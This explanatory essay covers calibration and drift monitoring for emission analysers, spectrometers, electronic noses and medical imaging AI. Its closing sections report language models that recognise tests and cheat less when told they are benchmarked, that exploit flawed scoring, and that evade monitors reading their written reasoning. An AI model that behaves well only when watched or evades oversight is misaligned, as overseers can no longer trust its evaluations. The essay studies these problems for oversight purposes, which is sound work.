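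EN 14181 has been in force for more than 20 years, but that doesn't show how well it works. *Evolution of Electronic Noses from Research Objects to Engineered Environmental Odour Monitoring* (2019), a review of quality standards, calls it a validated approach for emission analysers but gives no error or failure rates. The English guidance does report how one rule worked in practice. Under the standard, a plant needs a new calibration if, in more than five weeks between yearly tests, more than 5% of the week's readings fall outside the calibrated range. Plants with low emissions and occasional spikes kept triggering this rule, and recalibrating brought no improvement. The guidance now allows 10%. The standard itself is under revision, according to *Introduction to Quality Assurance of Continuous Emissions Monitoring* by Gasmet, which makes analysers.

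### How a control chart detects a small shift

Readings of the same gas vary a little from check to check because temperature and pressure affect the analyser. An operator who adjusts the instrument after every check makes this worse. If the variation is random, correcting for the last error carries that error into the next reading and doubles the variance. The English guidance therefore tells operators to leave the analyser alone unless it has drifted, and a control chart helps them judge whether it has.

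If an incinerator's daily emission limit for nitrogen oxides is 100 milligrams per cubic metre, the guidance suggests a standard deviation of 2 for its analyser. Suppose the operator checks the analyser every week with a gas that should read 100.

The simplest chart, named after Walter Shewhart, has action limits at three standard deviations, here 94 and 106. A healthy analyser crosses them by chance in about one check in 370. If its average reading rises by one standard deviation, to 102, the upper limit is only two standard deviations away, and each check has a 2.3% chance of crossing it. The chart then takes an average of 1/0.023, or about 44, checks to give a signal, which is about ten months if checks are weekly.

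The Shewhart chart is slow because it judges each reading alone. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations in the same direction:

S_new = max(0, S_old + z − 0.5)

Here z is the latest reading's distance above the target in standard deviations. The allowance of 0.5 stops chance variation from building up, and the chart signals when S exceeds a threshold, in this case 5. A second sum does the same for readings below the target. This invented series has an average of 102.2:

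| Check | Reading | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 102 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 105 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 101 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 102 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 103 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 99 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 103 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 104 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

The CUSUM signals at the tenth check, although no reading has reached the Shewhart limit of 106. Ten checks is also about the average for a shift of this size. The next table gives the average number of checks before each chart signals, assuming a sudden shift and independent, normally distributed readings:

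| Shift in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM chart detects small shifts much faster and gives fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart detects large shifts slightly faster, so some laboratories run both.

CEN's *Stationary source emissions* (2004), the first edition of EN 14181, included CUSUM charts in a binding annex. The English guidance now lets operators use either CUSUM or Shewhart charts. According to Envirotech Online, operators of large combustion plants generally prefer Shewhart charts with limits derived from their emission limits, because they find the standard's method of setting limits too complicated for routine use. The guidance also tells them not to make minor adjustments until several span readings have crossed the action limits,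 which further delays correction. A small error can therefore persist for months at a plant that follows every rule. This may be harmless at a plant well below its emission limit, where a 2% error rarely matters.

A control chart is also only as reliable as its reference sample. If the bottled gas has decayed, the chart will signal a fault in a working analyser. A slightly stronger replacement bottle can hide a real loss of sensitivity.

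### Residual checks in drug factories

Drug manufacturers use near-infrared spectrometers to measure the active ingredient in tablets without destroying them. The calibration model represents each spectrum as a combination of a set of patterns. Software can check every tablet by finding the combination closest to its spectrum and adding up the squares of the differences, or residuals, between the two. This check needs no sample of known content, so it is a label-free monitor.

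Suppose an ingredient absorbs light at three wavelengths in the proportions 1:2:1, and the model allows only multiples of that pattern. A reading of (2, 4, 2) fits perfectly and gives an amount of 2. If moisture adds 3 to the last wavelength, the reading becomes (2, 4, 5). The closest multiple is (2.5, 5, 2.5), so the model overestimates the ingredient by a quarter. But the squared residuals add up to 0.25 + 1 + 6.25 = 7.5, so the software can reject the result.

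This check can't detect a fault that follows the expected pattern. If the spectrometer's response weakens by 10% at every wavelength, the reading falls to (1.8, 3.6, 1.8). The residuals are zero, and the tablet appears to contain 10% less of the ingredient than it does. A weakened gas sensor creates the same ambiguity, because its reading looks like that of a working sensor exposed to less gas.

Because residual checks miss some kinds of error, manufacturers also analyse some tablets with a slower laboratory method and compare the results. If the differences grow, or a supplier changes a raw material, they add recent samples to the calibration and test the updated model on samples they kept out of it. The laboratory comparisons catch errors that the residual checks miss but cover only a few tablets, so a factory still needs the residual checks, which cover every tablet. This practice is routine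 in the industry, but its wide use doesn't show how many wrong results it prevents.

### Deciding when to calibrate

Most of these regimes use fixed intervals, although some sensors drift much faster than others. Hurst, Kalinichev and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Those Who Drift Are Lost*, proposed giving more of a fixed number of calibrations to the sensors with the most uncertain readings. For each sensor, their method fits a smooth curve to the baseline and sensitivity found in past calibrations and estimates how uncertain the curve has become. It then sets

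calibration rate = minimum rate + spare rate × (sensor's share of total uncertainty)

For example, suppose there are enough calibrations for each of four sensors to get one every 40 hours, and no sensor may go more than 100 hours without one. The total budget is 4/40 = 0.1 calibrations per hour. Meeting the 100-hour limit takes 4/100 = 0.04, which leaves 0.06 to divide according to uncertainty. A sensor with 70% of the total uncertainty gets 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.052 per hour, or one calibration about every 19 hours. The other three, with 10% each, get one about every 63 hours. The full method moves towards these rates gradually.

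The team tested the new schedule on four dissolved-oxygen sensors in a tank of water over 17 days. They alternately bubbled air and nitrogen through the water, so the true oxygen level swung between full saturation and zero. Compared with fixed intervals, the new schedule reduced the mean squared error across the four sensors by 11.4% on average. Most of the gain came from one unstable sensor, whose typical error fell by up to 44%. When the starting interval was only ten hours, the new schedule made the overall error about 10% worse.

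The experiment also showed that a drift model can do little without fresh calibrations. The model reduced the error on all four sensors when it could use calibrations from both before and after each reading. With only past calibrations, which are all a live instrument would have, it helped one sensor and made almost no difference to the other three.

A schedule like this works for drift that resembles past drift. If a vapour suddenly poisons the steadiest sensor, its estimated uncertainty will remain low and it may go longest without calibration, although the cap on the interval limits the delay. A trial with four sensors in one tank is also limited evidence for managing a whole network, especially as the reference sensor was unavailable about 40% of the time.

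### Why electronic noses did not fit in

All these checks need either a sample with a known answer or a better instrument for comparison. Neither is easy to get for an electronic nose at a compost plant. *Evolution of Electronic Noses from Research Objects to Engineered Environmental Odour Monitoring* explains that environmental odours are typically mixtures of hundreds of compounds and that nobody can reproduce them exactly. The smell of compost also changes with the waste, the weather and the age of the heap.

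An engineer can use n-butanol to check that the sensors respond as they did last month, but this doesn't test the learned category. The nose could respond normally to butanol after losing its response to the sulphur compounds that distinguish one source from another. Or the sensors could be unchanged while the plant takes in a new kind of waste that smells different from the training samples. To test the category "compost", the engineer has to expose the nose to real compost odour and have people confirm what it is.

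When samples share an ingredient, a simple reference can be more useful. In *Drift compensation of the electronic nose in the development of instruments*, Shuba, Kuchmenko and Menzhulina (2021) worked with blood, urine and other samples that are mostly water. Each day they measured distilled water three to five times on an array of eight sensors, then divided the sample readings by the average for water. They tracked the array for six months on a multivariate control chart, which can detect an unusual combination of readings even when each sensor is within its own limits. The chart's moving average gives recent readings more weight, so, like a CUSUM, it builds up evidence of small shifts. They report that the method worked when they classified blood and water samples over four months. That task is much easier than telling healthy blood from diseased blood, which distilled water can't test.

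EN 14181 also fits electronic noses badly because any change to a nose's software after calibration formally invalidates the result. The 2019 review makes this point in discussing a proposal to apply the standard to electronic noses, and it recommends locking and encrypting the settings. This would rule out a nose that keeps retraining itself, like the one in Karlsruhe, unless someone verified it again after each update.

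Some authorities began to rely on electronic noses before these problems were solved. French rules let rendering plants, which process animal remains, take fewer periodic odour measurements if they install a nose for continuous monitoring. In Puglia, in southern Italy, authorities commonly require noses around landfills. At one landfill, the system alerted the local authority when the estimated odour stayed above 500 odour units per cubic metre for more than five minutes. Its estimates correlated poorly with readings from a separate hydrogen sulphide analyser. This doesn't support the alerts, but it doesn't prove the nose wrong, because hydrogen sulphide is only one part of the smell.

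### Three national documents

The first attempt to write standards for electronic noses began in 2001, with European Commission funding, and produced none. The instruments differed too much, the goals were too broad, and industry showed little interest in a common data format. Three national documents followed:

| | NTA 9055 (Netherlands, 2012) | VDI 3518-3 (Germany, 2018) | UNI1605848 (Italy, proposed in 2019) |
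|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | None specified | At least three standard gases, under varying conditions | The maker measures and declares the sensors' responses, including the effects of humidity and temperature |
| Test against human judgement | Describes training on people's observations, but no test | Comparison with a panel of human assessors | At least 15 paired measurements at the site, on at least four days |
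| Pass mark | None | Interference may change the result by no more than 30% | No minimum; the buyer judges whether the declared performance is good enough |
| Main weakness, according to the review | Too general to standardise anything | Fixed minimums may be premature for a young technology | Few details of how to carry out the tests |

The German guideline gives buyers the clearest guarantee, but its standard gases can't represent every odour an electronic nose will encounter. The Italian project comes closest to EN 14181. The project tests the whole trained system on real odours and lets users check later whether the instrument still has the properties its maker declared.

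Fifteen pairs is a small number, however. If a nose labelled all 15 samples correctly, its true accuracy could still be as low as about 82%, since a nose that accurate would get a perfect score one time in 20. Four days is also too short to show how accurate the categories remain over a year of drift. The later checks with reference gases would catch a change in the sensors, but not a change in the odour.

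The review reported that, as of 2019, there was no known validation of any scheme designed for electronic noses. Nobody had used such a scheme to compare different instruments, so there was no evidence that a nose that passed would work better in the field than one that failed.

### The European working group

In 2015, the European standards organisation CEN gave a working group, WG41, six years to write a common standard. The group held 20 meetings but did not produce a final draft by the deadline. Its leader, van Harreveld, explains why.

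The group agreed early to treat each instrument as a black box and test only its output. It concluded that no reference material could represent odour in general, because people can smell about 10,000 compounds at concentrations that span six orders of magnitude. It decided that each nose needed to be validated at its own site with the odour it was meant to monitor. The group drafted procedures for detecting whether an odour is present and for naming its class.

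The group got stuck on the third task, estimating how strong an odour is. The reference method, a human panel, is imprecise and works only on individual bags of air, so a continuous comparison is impossible. Each comparison is also slow and expensive, which keeps the number of samples small. The group didn't want to assume a particular distribution for the errors either, so it chose a method based on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution but gives wide margins. If errors are normally distributed, 95% lie within about 2 standard deviations of the mean, whereas Chebyshev's inequality guarantees 95% only within about 4.5. Van Harreveld warned that margins this wide could make the test meaningless.

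WG41 later started again and divided the work into three parts: definitions, technical specifications and quality checks, and field validation. *Working Group 41 of CEN Dealing with IOMSs Met in Paris* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the group went through about 150 comments on the first two parts, more than 110 of them from Spain. The group had finished drafting those two parts, except for a few unresolved comments, but was still working on field validation.

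DIN's *Instrumental Odour Monitoring Systems (IOMS)* (2026), a project page from the German standards body, lists the first part of the standard as a draft, prEN 18443-1, issued in November 2026. The draft is not meant to show that an electronic nose can replace a human panel for measuring odour concentration, and it excludes health and safety monitoring and the direct assessment of annoyance.

The part that would test learned categories at real sites is less advanced. BSI's *CEN/TC 264*, a consultation by the British standards body, covers a proposal to make field validation a formal work item. It notes that no European standard yet harmonises the use of these instruments, which is still true as of early December 2026.

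## How deployed AI is checked, and how well the checks do

Few operators of AI have a reference as convenient as the certified gas used to check an electronic nose, so much of the research on checking deployed models concerns label-free monitors, which track a model's inputs, its confidence or its agreement with other models. Some of the best evidence comes from radiology, because hospitals keep their images and a radiologist usually writes a report on each one.

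### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The usual tool is a two-sample test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between two sets of data. Suppose a hospital has 200 X-rays from the month it approved a model and 200 from this week. Software reduces each image to a short list of numbers and measures how far apart the two sets lie. It then shuffles the 400 images, deals them into two new groups of 200 and measures the difference again. After 999 shuffles,

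p = (1 + b) / 1,000

where b is the number of shuffles that gave a difference at least as large as the real one. If b is 9, p is 0.01. Monitors often raise an alarm when p falls below 0.05. At that level, a hospital that tests every week will get two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes.

The simplest measure of difference is the distance between the two averages, but it misses changes in how widely the images vary. A popular alternative, maximum mean discrepancy, computes many curved functions of each image's numbers and compares the averages of those functions, which also change when the spread does.

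Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several such monitors on datasets they had altered in known ways. A two-sample test worked best after a pretrained classifier had reduced each image to a few numbers.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested the approach on a real change, the arrival of Covid-19 in March 2020. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after it by a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. Their monitor combined a compressed version of each image with the outputs of a classifier for 14 conditions. It signalled a change during the first wave, though with a delay, and again when the wave ended. The classifier's AUC, averaged over the 14 conditions, barely changed.

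Average AUC stayed stable despite the alarm, but that is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. AUC does not depend on the decision threshold, which is what failed in the mammography cases. A classifier with no category for a new disease can also label it normal while its AUC on the old diseases stays the same. In a separate experiment, Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of patients from one hospital. The averaged scores changed by less than 3%, but the scores for individual conditions were more sensitive.

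The monitor also needed a lot of images. With 500 in each group, it never came close to an alarm, however much the team raised the share of men. With 4,000, it raised an alarm when that share had risen by 40%. A large radiology provider might take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one would need months. Sensitivity also varied between patient groups, for reasons Kore and colleagues could not explain. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alarm, but it took a 30% increase in patients aged 65 and over to do so.

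### Alarms without harm and harm without alarms

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, found a cleaner way to test what an alarm means. They created changes inside a network that could not affect its answers. The last step of their networks is

z = Wh + b

where h is the network's internal description of an image (1,024 numbers), z is the list of scores for the different conditions, and W and b are fixed. Any change to h that W turns into zero leaves every score as it was.

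The two-sensor nose has the same property. Its classifier uses only x₁ − x₂, so if damp air adds 1 to both readings, ethanol moves from (2, 1) to (3, 2) and its label and confidence stay the same. A monitor that compared the raw readings with earlier ones would raise an alarm.

Badea and colleagues made harmless changes of three sizes to two public chest X-ray networks. A monitor of the networks' internal activity raised an alarm in all six cases. The networks' scores stayed the same to 13 decimal places, and a monitor of those scores raised no alarms.

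In a follow-up with two other networks, they also produced the opposite failure by altering the internal numbers just enough to raise every score by a constant. At the two larger sizes, this worsened the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the condition is present, 0 if not). The monitor of the scores caught all four of these cases, and the monitor of internal activity caught none. With the first two networks, the internal monitor had been more sensitive to this kind of change, so neither type is reliably better.

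Most real changes fall between these extremes. The team distorted images in 30 ways, including blur, noise, rotation and lower resolution, and fed them to the first two networks, giving 60 combinations of network and distortion. The internal monitor raised an alarm for 97% of these combinations, and the score monitor for 52%. In 22 of the 60, the distortion brought the stated probabilities closer to the observed frequencies.

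The best signal for predicting damage depended on how damage was defined. A simple baseline guessed that each kind of distortion would do the average harm of the other kinds. The shift in the average probability predicted the change in Brier score with less than half the baseline's error. For losses in AUC, its error was 63% higher than the baseline's, and a measure of internal activity predicted them best. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of error matters before it chooses a monitor.

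The first two networks also fell short of the minimum AUC of 0.75 that the team had set in advance. They scored 0.73 and 0.71 on the new images, and the team disclosed this but used them anyway. It is reassuring that the follow-up networks passed their own check and repeated the result on harmless changes, but artificial blur and rotation are only a rough stand-in for a new scanner.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

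An input alarm gives no accuracy figure, which is what an operator usually wants. Garg and colleagues, who proved that no estimator works for every shift, nevertheless proposed one that works in many cases. It takes three steps:

1. Run the model on labelled examples from the old conditions and record its error rate, say 10%.
2. Find the confidence level that 10% of those examples fall below, say 0.7.
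3. Count the share of new, unlabelled inputs that fall below 0.7. If it is 18%, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

The method only has to determine how many answers are wrong, not which ones. It assumes that the threshold from the old conditions still suits the new ones. There is always some threshold that would give the right count on the new data, but finding it requires labels.

The two-sensor nose shows what happens when the threshold no longer fits. Suppose half the samples are ethanol and half ammonia, and the old data gave a threshold of 0.8:

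| Sensitivity lost by sensor 1 | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 100% | 50% |

At 40%, the classifier labels ethanol correctly but with a confidence of only 0.65, so the method counts every ethanol sample as an error. At 60%, the classifier mislabels ethanol with the same low confidence, so the estimate is right. At 90%, when the sensor has almost stopped working, the classifier mislabels ethanol with a confidence of 0.92, so the estimate no longer includes these errors.

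The warning appears early and then disappears, as it does with average confidence. Deployed AI can fail in the same way. For example, the detectors of AI-made art labelled some newer fakes "human" with high confidence.

Another option is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors. Badea and colleagues tried this with a small predictor that used each image's scores and probabilities. It explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in error across images. They built it from half of a 4,000-image set and warn that it was a weak version of the method, so the result doesn't show how well a stronger version would work.

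### Disagreement between models

Another check compares a deployed model's answers with those of independent models that do the same task. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a check of this kind, built at Stanford for a commercial program that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The program gives a yes or no for each scan and marks suspicious slices, but hospitals can't inspect its internal activity. The team trained five other networks on 18,370 public scans and counted how many agreed with each of the program's answers.

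On 2,919 scans from Stanford, agreement was informative:

| | Program right | Program wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

A radiologist could therefore reasonably put more trust in an answer that all five networks shared. But all five also agreed on almost a quarter of the program's 592 errors, and these errors are the most dangerous because the monitor would make them look safer.

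The paper's counts imply that the program missed 532 of the 1,315 haemorrhages in the dataset. All five networks also missed 117 of those 532, or 22%. If each network had missed 40% of haemorrhages, as the program did, but independently of the program and of each other, all five would have missed only about 1% of the 532 (0.4⁵). Such a check depends on the models making independent errors, but very small bleeds are hard for every model.

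When bleeding is rare, the monitor helped a lot with the program's positive answers but hardly at all with its negative ones. Fang and colleagues calculated what would happen if radiologists re-read every scan with low agreement and always corrected the errors. When 5% of patients had a haemorrhage, this raised accuracy on the program's positive answers by 38%, with negligible unnecessary re-reading. Accuracy on its negative answers, which include the missed bleeds, rose by 0.4%, with 1.4% false alarms. The negative answers were already 98% accurate, so the networks had few misses to find among many healthy patients.

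These are calculations from stored scans, and no radiologist worked with the monitor in the study. Fang and colleagues suggest that a hospital could also detect drift by tracking the level of agreement over weeks, but they did not test this. Tracking agreement would catch a change that affects the models differently, but if a scanner fault blurred small bleeds for all six models, agreement might even rise.

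### Audits with known answers

Because every label-free monitor has such blind spots, a hospital that wants to know its model's accuracy has to check some answers against the truth. The number of cases it needs follows from a standard formula. Suppose the accuracy used to be p₀ and the hospital wants to notice if it has fallen to p₁. If it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall, it needs about

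n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

labelled cases. For a fall from 95% to 90%, the top line comes to 0.611. Dividing by 0.05 gives 12.2, and squaring that gives about 150. A healthy model would get seven or eight of the 150 wrong on average, and the hospital would act at about 12 or 13.

That is manageable if any patient will do. If the audit concerns a condition that one patient in a hundred has, and the hospital wants to know what share of those cases the model catches, it has to find 150 patients with the condition:

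| Fall in share of cases caught | Cases needed | Patients screened to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | 44 | 4,400 |
| 95% to 90% | 150 | 15,000 |
| 95% to 93% | 820 | 82,000 |
| 95% to 94% | 3,100 | 310,000 |

The formula also treats the original 95% as exactly known. If that figure was also estimated from a sample, each of the two samples needs about 340 cases to show a fall to 90%.

At the cancer rate in the London mammography trial, an audit would need nearly 19,000 women to include 150 cancers. The team could adjust the thresholds after 3,678 women because it was watching the recall rate. By the same formula, it takes only about 150 women to notice that a recall rate has doubled from 5% to 10%. Any monitoring scheme should therefore count the model's positive answers, even though this count can't distinguish a failing model from a change in the patients.

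Hospitals can reduce the work of auditing in several ways, but each has a drawback. Checking only the scans that the model flagged is quick but finds none of the cases it missed. A stored collection of confirmed cases provides plenty of positives, but testing on stored images can't reveal changes in the scanner. Software can now extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports, which gives a label for nearly every scan, but Kore and colleagues warn that such labels can drift too. They cite evidence that doctors write more negatively about obese patients, so a rise in the number of obese patients could distort labels that a language model extracts from the notes.

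Kore and colleagues propose using an input monitor to decide when to audit. This is a sensible way to add audits, but relying on it alone would be a mistake, because some changes in the experiments of Badea and colleagues harmed the output without triggering a monitor. Some audits should therefore happen on fixed dates, like the yearly comparison for chimney analysers.

### Monitoring programmes in radiology

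Fang and colleagues describe radiology AI as "commonly unmonitored" after deployment. Hospitals that do check it typically compare its past answers with labels that radiologists make by hand, which takes so much work that most of these checks are small. This is a general description, not a survey, so it doesn't establish what share of hospitals monitor their AI at all.

The largest organised effort is Assess-AI, which the American College of Radiology (2024) launched in November 2024 and calls the world's first quality registry for imaging AI. Participating hospitals submit the AI's results, details of the patient and scan, and information from the radiologist's report. According to Axis Imaging News, the registry tracks how stable each algorithm is and how often its results match the reports. Each hospital can compare its figures with those of others that use the same or a similar product.

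That comparison gives a hospital a benchmark it can't produce alone. If its program suddenly flags twice as many scans while the same program elsewhere is steady, the cause is probably local, such as a scanner upgrade. If the flag rate jumps everywhere in one week, an update to the program is a more likely cause. A fault that every site has had from the start would be part of the benchmark and so look normal, as with the three noses that one vapour had poisoned in the same way.

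Agreement with the report is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. A haemorrhage that both the program and the radiologist miss counts as a match. Radiologists who see the program's answer before writing the report may repeat its mistakes, which would raise the agreement rate.

In 2026 the American College of Radiology approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, which sets out steps for hospitals to follow, and published the technical design of its Assess-AI registry. *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI* (Fornell) reports that a portal shows hospitals how well their AI is working over time and helps them detect drift. Gas detector companies can cite failure rates from millions of function tests. A comparable count of the faults Assess-AI has exposed would be much stronger evidence than a description of its features.

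On 30 September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical AI for sale, asked the public how people currently measure the performance of medical AI in real use (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). It wanted "strategies for identifying and managing performance drift", including ways to detect changes in inputs and outputs, and gave until 1 December to reply. The request places no duty on anyone, but it shows that the regulator was still collecting basic information on how to monitor these devices in late 2025, when many were already in use.

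### Models that recognise a test

A gas sensor responds to a cylinder of carbon monoxide in the same way whether or not the exposure is a test, but a language model may respond differently during a test because its input can reveal that it is being evaluated. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), summarised in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, meaning that its output more often indicated that it had identified its situation as a test.

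Awareness matters for an audit only if it changes the behaviour that the audit measures. A small experiment suggests that it can. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a deliberately planted opportunity to cheat. On some runs, the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour:

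| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 hardly cheated on most of the other planted tasks, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had accidental flaws. It seemed to peralice to exploit weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, which cheated about three times as often on the planted tasks. If so, the planted tasks made Fable 5.2, the newer model, look better than it was. The work took only a couple of days, peralice calls it very tentative, and the table covers only one task.

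A revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns about the company's own results that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Mowshowitz goes further and argues that tests probably become more misleading as models improve, so a new model with the same score as the old one has likely got worse. That is a plausible guess, but the same tests can't confirm it.

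All this evidence concerns language models that carry out tasks. A network that only scores mammograms has not been trained in a way that rewards behaving well during a test. It can still respond to accidental signs of a test, just as the image detectors learned to recognise JPEG files. For both kinds of model, auditors get a fairer result by drawing cases from ordinary use than by preparing special ones. With a language model, this means reading real conversations, which privacy rules may restrict.

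### Monitors of internal activity

Developers of language models also monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This works only while the written reasoning reflects what determines the answer. The GPT-6.2 card reports that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could.

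Lindsey, whose team studies the inner workings of Claude, writes that such changes make it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's internal activity. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI, says in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

The chest X-ray experiments suggest one reason for caution, since internal activity can change a great deal without affecting the output. A monitor trained to recognise one kind of misbehaviour partly avoids this problem, but it is also a classifier with a learned category and a threshold. The tests of transferred probes showed that the threshold may no longer fit after developers update the model.

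Such a monitor is hard to check when the misbehaviour it looks for is rare. If the misbehaviour occurs in one conversation in 10,000, an audit would need 150 examples to detect a fall from 95% to 90% in the share caught, and finding them in ordinary use would mean reviewing about 1.5 million conversations. Developers can produce examples much faster by staging them, but the model may recognise a staged example as a test.
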